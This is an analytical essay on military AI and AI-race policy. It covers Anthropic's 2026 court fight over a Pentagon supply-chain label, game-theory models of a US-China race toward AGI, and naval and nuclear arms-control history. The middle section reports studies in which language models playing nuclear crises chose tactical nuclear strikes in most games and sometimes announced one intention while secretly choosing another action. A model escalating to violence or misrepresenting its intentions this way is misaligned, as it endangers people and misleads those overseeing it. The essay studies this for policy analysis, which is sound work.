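| Main ruling | August 27: largely for Anthropic | September 25: for the department, by 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim based largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

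The appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

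The department has a serious argument about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander under fire can't wait for a supplier to respond. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The appeals court upheld only Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain, which is narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced.

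On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

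### What refusing cost, and what other suppliers did

Anthropic told the California court that it estimated the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million maximum it could have earned from the agreement. The March injunction limited the actual damage, but more than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

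Suppliers who share Anthropic's concerns are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two of them compete for military contracts worth 10, and keeping the two limits in force is worth 3 to each. If both insist on the limits, the department has no other supplier, so it accepts them and splits the contracts between the two companies.

| | The other insists | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 8 | 0 |
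| **Give way** | 10 | 5 |

Each supplier earns more by giving way, whatever the other does, though both would prefer to insist on their limits together. A supplier that doesn't care about the limits has no dilemma and takes the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised its concerns. A company with strong principles might accept losing one contract, but the wider ban also put its business with other customers at risk. Suppliers could try to refuse together, but an agreement between competitors on the terms they offer might break competition law.

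OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. OpenAI had probably been negotiating before Anthropic's punishment began, so its decision is better evidence of ordinary rivalry than of fear of similar punishment. The evidence of fear is clearer among the government's other contractors. Their trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that members feared similar treatment without any findings against them. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity.

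*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, had already warned contractors that "any lawful use" terms would clash with common safety policies. It suggested that some contractors might need one product for the military and another for everyone else.

How much a supplier loses by refusing also depends on how easily the government can replace it. In April, while the injunction was in force, news reports described the National Security Agency using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. A supplier with an ordinary product couldn't count on the government still wanting it after a refusal.

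### How machine speed shortens human decisions

Contract limits on autonomous weapons matter more as the rest of an operation speeds up. Suppose staff need 10 minutes to find a target and plan a strike, and an officer needs another 20 to check the plan. Removing the check would make the process three times as fast. If AI cuts the first stage to one minute, the check takes up 20 of the 21 minutes, and removing it would make the process 21 times as fast.

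An adversary's choices add to the pressure. If the other side can move its launchers in 15 minutes, a 21-minute process is too slow to hit them. One side shortens the check, the other moves faster, and the first has to shorten it again. Each step also makes the next one easier, because officers who approve hundreds of machine recommendations get less practice at planning, and a force that cuts its planning staff can't quickly go back. The force may still require human approval, but an officer with 30 seconds per target can do little more than agree.

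AI can also give people more time. If a missile will land in 15 minutes and analysts need 10 to confirm the warning, a leader has five minutes to decide. If AI can confirm it in one minute, the leader has 14. Machine speed helps here because the missile's flight time is fixed, but it hurts when the deadline depends on how fast the adversary acts. Kempkey and colleagues note that Cold War leaders often had hours to decide, which helped them keep smaller wars from drawing in the great powers. They consider it plausible that wartime pressure will lead militaries to deploy less controllable AI, but only if safer systems are much slower or less capable.

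### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the US and China have discussed human control of military AI more broadly. AI could still shape the advice leaders receive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

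At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The rates for each model were:

| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

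No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won six of eight. In his main text, Payne attributes both of its all-out wars to accidents that escalated already extreme choices, but some of his footnotes describe the wars as deliberate.

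The difference in wins comes from only 12 games, and a difference that large would appear about 6% of the time even if deadlines had no effect. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Some prompts included a statement that a player's opportunity might not come again, and the game rewarded winning. No people played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

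Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

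Part of the gap arises because Payne's models had to decide repeatedly. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of independent decisions would do so at least once in 45% of crises with 30 decisions. That is well below 95%, so the opponent's escalation and the aim of winning probably mattered too. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions left out ordinary diplomatic moves, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally, and had no human answers for comparison either.

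Their most useful finding for a military buyer is that the answers were unstable. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had models decide the last round of a scripted crisis, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An officer who asks such a model once can't tell whether it would give the same advice again. Asking it several times and comparing the answers would help, but that is another check someone could cut to save time.

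## The United States and China, and which game they are playing

American officials and technology companies often justify moving fast on AI by pointing to China. On this view, both countries might like to slow down, but neither can safely do so alone, which makes their rivalry a prisoner's dilemma. Critics answer that if the technology might kill everyone, a country has no reason to rush while its rival holds back, which makes the rivalry a stag hunt. What diplomats should try to do depends on which game it is, since assuring each side that the other will hold back can be enough to settle a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma.

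### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the contest as a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk.

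Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B for adopting the technology later. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower one has a chance x below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

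(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, when c is larger. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth 16 before the cost.

| Shared cost of haste | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt |

Even an enormous c does not make it safe to hold back alone. Once one country accelerates, both pay c whatever the other does, so the other may as well accelerate too. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above

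(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

The trust the two countries need in each other falls as haste becomes more dangerous, from 64% when c is 25 to 16% when c is 100.

This result relies on the assumption that a second racing country adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that one racing country lowers each side's payoff by 10 and two lower it by 30. The payoffs T, R, P and S become 66, 60, 30 and 34, which makes the game chicken, and each country would hold back if its rival seemed determined to race. If the reductions are 25 and 50, holding back is best whatever the other country does. Abraham and colleagues list this change as a possible extension of their model. It seems important because two hurried projects are probably more likely to cause an accident than one.

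### Racing when AGI could arrive in any year

In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries play again. Meanwhile they earn returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline pace and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If both countries must fix their pace at the start, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

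((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with c at 10, the left side is about 0.7 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and 6 if the chance is 50%. Steady development must therefore have a higher payoff than racing alone before AGI arrives, by a margin that grows as AGI gets closer. That condition looks hard to meet, since a company with a stronger model can usually sell it straight away.

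Countries that can respond to each other have better prospects, because each can play grim trigger and answer acceleration with acceleration. To see the effect of that threat by itself, suppose ordinary AI pays the same at any pace. Racing in secret then helps a country only if AGI arrives before its rival notices. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, restraint pays when

(1 − pᵏ)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

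If c is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint survives even if cheating would go unnoticed for nine years. If the annual chance is 50%, restraint survives only if the rival would notice cheating within one year. Verification therefore has to get faster as AGI approaches, which is also when each side has the most to hide.

The model keeps p the same at both paces, so racing changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. In reality, racing would presumably make AGI arrive sooner and leave less time to detect cheating.

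### The case for a stag hunt

The stag hunt argument starts from the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) has a probability r of losing control of it. If the builder keeps control, it gets W and its rival gets L. If it loses control, both get D, a large negative number. If neither country builds it, both get 0.

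A lone builder expects (1 − r)W + rD. That is worse than 0, so a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, when

r > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50% before the game becomes a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. With W at 100, L at −100 and D at −900, the payoffs are:

| Risk of doom | T | R | P | S | Game |
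|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0 | −45 | −140 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | −180 | −260 | Stag hunt |

The threshold does not depend on L, so fear of losing to China, or to America, can't by itself turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, however terrible losing would be.

It can still wreck an agreement. At a 20% risk, a country with these payoffs should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 71% sure. So if the race is a stag hunt, a stable agreement could exist, but frightened governments may still fail to reach it.

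The two models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if haste is fairly safe and a stag hunt if it is dangerous enough. The bigger difference is in what counts as restraint. In the RAND model, a country that holds back keeps developing AI at a safer pace, and somebody still wins the 100. In the stag hunt argument, nobody builds superintelligence, so everyone avoids its dangers but also misses its benefits. A government that expects AI to cure cancer might accept a slower pace but refuse to stop.

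### Unequal beliefs, other racers and a head start

Both models assume that the two sides agree on how large the danger is. Suppose Washington puts the risk of doom at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%, with the payoffs in the second table. Washington does better by building, whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but since Washington won't, Beijing builds too and gets −180 instead of −260. Washington then sees China racing and concludes that it was right to build.

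There are signs of such a gap. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while President Xi said AI must develop under human control. But leaders' speeches are poor evidence of what their governments believe. A country that is behind has a reason to talk about danger even if it plans to catch up.

Other racers weaken the case for restraint. In the RAND model with c at 20, the game is a stag hunt, because a country that accelerates alone gains 16 and loses 20. If there is a 30% chance that a third country or a company will rush ahead and cause the same loss, restraint saves only 14 on average, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37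 countries. Most of those are probably far from the frontier. American companies are a more immediate problem because they also race one another. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that a government sets its country's pace.

A head start can remove the leader's interest in a deal. In the stag hunt argument, suppose one country would win an open race nine times in ten and the risk of doom is 5%. Its expected payoff is 31 if both countries build and 0 if neither does, so for the leader the game is deadlock. Its rival's expected payoff from the same race is −121, so the rival would much prefer that neither built. The leader prefers the race until the risk passes about 8%.

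Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead partly so that it could use some of that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead that way. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

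Promises alone do little in either game. In the RAND stag hunt with c at 25, a country that secretly plans to accelerate gets 51 if its rival holds back and 35 if its rival accelerates too. It will therefore promise restraint to get its rival to hold back, just as a sincere country would, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

Even imperfect inspection does much better. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will hold back, and inspectors would catch a cheat 60% of the time without ever accusing an honest country. A clean report raises that estimate to 71%, above the 64% this game requires. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation needs ways to share information and verify commitments, even when both countries would prefer to cooperate.

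### How a close race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of such a race. The model shows how far the winner cuts its precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, so e measures the enmity between teams.

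If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.5 takes half the possible precautions, and one with a lead of 0.1 takes a tenth of them.

With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
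|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity between the teams makes the race much safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own.

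Verification can still help, because a country has a reason to take precautions if an inspector confirms that its rival is taking them. But a test score showing that the rival is a month behind gives the country a reason to hurry. The practical difficulty is that an inspector inside a laboratory may learn about both the rival's precautions and its progress.

### Sabotage and pre-emption

Governments can also slow their rivals down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where cooperation brings the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Only adding shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

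Jim Mitre of RAND gave the Senate an example of a wonder weapon, a first cyberattack so effective that it "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike" (The Washington Times, 2025). Such a weapon could also explain why repetition can help in the RAND model but doesn't in Root's, since a disarmed country can't punish anybody in the next round.

The temptation to strike first depends on how much a country would lose by striking. Suppose it would lose 100 if its rival won, and an attack would certainly stop the rival. If it would lose 30 by attacking, it should strike once it thinks the rival has more than a 30% chance of winning. If it would lose only 5 by launching a covert cyberattack, that threshold falls to 5%. Some strategists want to build a system of deterrence on this, in which each side refrains from rushing to build superintelligence because the other would sabotage the attempt.

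Rendall and colleagues doubt that such attacks would be reliable. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and bombing a data centre would be extremely dangerous because both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and may not think it is worth a war. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

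*The Suicide Region* uses pre-emption to explain why both countries are speeding up AI development while admitting the chance of catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait when an investment is very uncertain, but Tan argues that the fear of arriving second outweighs the value of waiting.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AI development could make the rivalry more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think that AI could reduce the misperceptions that lead to war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience would help in most of these models, because a country that can survive coming second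 has less reason to race or strike.

### Chips, copying and a narrow gap

American policy has not followed a consistent plan to win. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, then loosened the controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chip under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as evidence that the government has not always behaved as if it were in a race. But the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Two months later the United States tightened the restrictions again, just before Trump met Xi (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

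Export controls are a mild form of the sabotage in Root's model. They may give the United States a safer lead, but they also encourage China to build its own supply. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. This is a security dilemma, because measures that Washington considers protective look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China down.

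The two countries also argue about copying. American companies such as OpenAI have accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July 2026, Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda when the two leaders met in September.

Copying reduces the advantage of being first. In the RAND example with c at 10, suppose copying raises the second country's payoff, B, from 20 to 60. Accelerating alone then adds only 8 to a country's payoff and subtracts 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If Washington stopped distillation, it would restore the advantage of being first and the reason to race. American companies still have good commercial reasons to object to copying, and a copied model could spread dangerous abilities to people who would never have developed them.

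China's best open models, which anyone can download, seem to be only months behind the best public American ones. American companies have stronger models they have not released, so the full gap is probably larger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a rival this close would take few precautions.

But a small gap doesn't show what Chinese companies are trying to achieve, because they would want strong models even if they only hoped to sell chatbots and factory software.

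### The leaders' meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, but Stan notes that they signed nothing. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how promising the new channels were.

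The September meeting in Washington produced two modest arrangements: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

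The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) kept "AI". This could cause confusion, because if "super intelligence" covers every chatbot, negotiators will need another name for the systems that might escape control.

An incident channel can help with the mistakes that make tit for tat fail, though it can't show whether either country is holding back. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. Without an explanation, Beijing might treat the break-in as an attack and retaliate, and Washington might then respond to the retaliation. A phone call could prevent the first retaliation if Beijing believed the explanation.

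In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance. They remained far apart on anything broader, as a Euronews headline shows: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports a brief hug but no settlement over AI chips and export controls.

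The most specific promise came out the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. A foreign inspector could count missiles but would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely clicked "approve", so either country could easily make the promise and secretly break it.

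These meetings are consistent with either game. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma would make promises that commit them to little, and so would countries in a stag hunt that didn't yet trust each other. Stronger evidence of a stag hunt would be a step that a country planning to race would refuse, such as letting foreign inspectors monitor its largest data centres.

### Whether China is after the same prize

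Rendall and colleagues find little public sign, in what China says or does, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although much of the American debate assumes that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about getting AI widely used.

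The difference would change the game. Suppose China values coming first at 60 and second at 50, because most of the benefit comes from using AI, while the United States still values them at 100 and 20. The values of x and c stay at 0.3 and 10.

| | T | R | P | S | Game from its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| China | 47 | 55 | 45 | 43 | Stag hunt |

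China would hold back if it expected the United States to do the same. But the United States does better by accelerating no matter what China does, so China accelerates too, and an observer sees both countries racing. A treaty that changed only American incentives could stop them both if China trusted it. Negotiators who assumed China had the same incentives as the United States might demand Chinese concessions first and never discover that such a treaty could work.

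The evidence on China's aims is thin, though. A government could pursue superintelligence without announcing it, and a shortage of chips could make a country concentrate on applications regardless of what it hoped to build later. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public, and cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, the numbers in the second row will move towards those in the first.

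### Whether talk of a race helps create one

American politicians and executives have talked about an AI race for years. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

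Some of those people probably believe it. Others have something to gain, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation argue that rules would let competitors catch up. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

Such talk could start a race by lowering trust. In the RAND stag hunt with c at 25, each country needs to be 64% sure that the other will hold back. A government that is 70% sure will hold back too. If a year of speeches about victory lowers its confidence to 60%, it will accelerate, even though the technology and payoffs are the same. The players who cooperated less when they heard the name "Wall Street Game" behaved similarly, though students playing for small stakes are a weak guide to governments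 with intelligence agencies.

Nobody has shown that American speeches changed a particular Chinese decision, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. There is better evidence that rivalry affects how each side interprets the other. Asia Times reported that when Washington proposed the September talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators took the offer as a sign that the Americans feared they were losing. Export controls on chips could produce the same suspicion without any speeches, and a Chinese official judging American intentions would probably give the controls more weight than the speeches.

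## Naval and nuclear treaties that limited earlier arms races

Governments have agreed to limit their weapons before, even when they distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. In 1922, the United States and Japan capped their battleships, although each navy considered the other its most likely enemy. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers. Both agreements slowed the buildup of the weapons they covered, but much of the competition shifted to weapons they left unrestricted.

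### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began competing to build warships. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than 50 new first-line ships, with which the American fleet would have surpassed the British one, according to a U.S. Navy history. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, followed by four ships with 46-centimetre guns, larger than those on any battleship then afloat. By 1921 Japan's navy was spending about a third of the government's budget.

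American voters rejected Wilson's agenda in 1920, and his successor, Warren Harding, took up arms limitation as a popular cause. Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing a ten-year halt to battleship building and the scrapping of 1.8 million tons of ships, about the weight of fifty battleships of the largest size the treaty later allowed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference*, Hughes stunned his audience by naming specific ships.

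Hughes also proposed that the American, British and Japanese fleets stay in the ratio 10:10:6. The First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes this as an "anchor" for the bargaining that followed. Japan wanted 7 instead of 6 because its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defending one. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 10:7 and 1.67 times at 10:6. A ratio that made Japan safe by this rule would also have made it harder for the Americans to defend the Philippines.

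Japan accepted 6, and in return the three powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. An American fleet without a strong base nearby would be less of a threat to Japan. Hughes also knew that Japan would settle for 6 because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions, an advantage that negotiators can't count on.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Two days after the signing, the US Navy struck the battleship *Washington* from its list. The ship was already afloat and about three quarters finished, and the Navy later sank the hull as a target.

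The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took about three years to build, in a large yard at a known port, so a rival that saw one under construction had time to respond. A ship's weight was harder to check than the number of ships. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over its permitted weight.

### The move into cruisers

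The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies kept building them, and the maximum size soon became the standard, because a smaller cruiser would probably lose to one built to the limit.

President Calvin Coolidge called another conference in Geneva in 1927 to close the gap. France and Italy stayed away, and the talks failed because Britain and the United States, though on friendly terms, disagreed about what to count. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. In 1929 the US Congress authorised 15 more cruisers.

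The London treaty of 1930 finally capped the number of heavy cruisers, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It also extended the halt on building battleships to the end of 1936. Japan then designed "light" cruisers whose gun mountings it could later swap for 8-inch ones, and it swapped them after the treaties lapsed.

The London treaty split the Japanese navy. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi pushed it through, and an ultranationalist shot him a few months later. Officers who opposed limits gradually gained control. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker agreement without Japan in 1936. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits expired. That November Japan began the *Yamato*, with the 46-centimetre guns planned for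 the ships it had cancelled in the 1920s.

### Missiles, launchers and warheads

Missiles were much harder to count than ships, and American officials misjudged how many the Soviet Union had. In the late 1950s many feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet long-range missiles, and the true figure was lower. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force over the rest of the decade.

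Satellites also made a limit possible, because they let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile launchers. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of launchers for five years and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. A separate treaty limited missile defences to two sites in each country, because a country with good defences might strike first and hope to stop whatever missiles the other side had left. Fearing this, the other side would want more missiles to be sure that some got through.

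*Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) notes that the agreements of the 1970s did not restrain the number of deployed warheads. Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. The United States had started fitting three warheads to each new Minuteman missile in 1970. By the middle of the decade, 450 of its 1,000 Minuteman launchers held missiles with one warhead and 550 held missiles with three, for a total of 2,100 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles that could carry even more.

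This substitution made the security dilemma worse. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 can destroy only half of the other side's missiles. If every missile carries three, an attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. Each side therefore has more reason to fire first in a crisis, even though the number of launchers has not changed.

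Limits on warheads required closer inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles, let inspectors watch, and allow inspectors to be stationed outside a missile factory in each country. A ban on a whole class is easier to check than a cap, since finding a single missile proves a violation. Even so, the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

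### New START and the year after it

The last US-Russian nuclear treaty, New START (2010), limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. It did not cover tactical weapons or, according to ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon. Russia halted inspections in 2023 over American military support for Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Russia Arms Control Treaty Set to Expire*.

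In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty ended, Trump rejected an extension and called for a better treaty (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026). Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

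That is a form of tit for tat, but without inspections each side will be slower to notice a defection. The quickest way to defect is to "upload", or move stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. Uploading requires no new missiles, so it gives a rival less warning than building a battleship did. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington started an uploading race. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argued in October that the administration would be right to upload.

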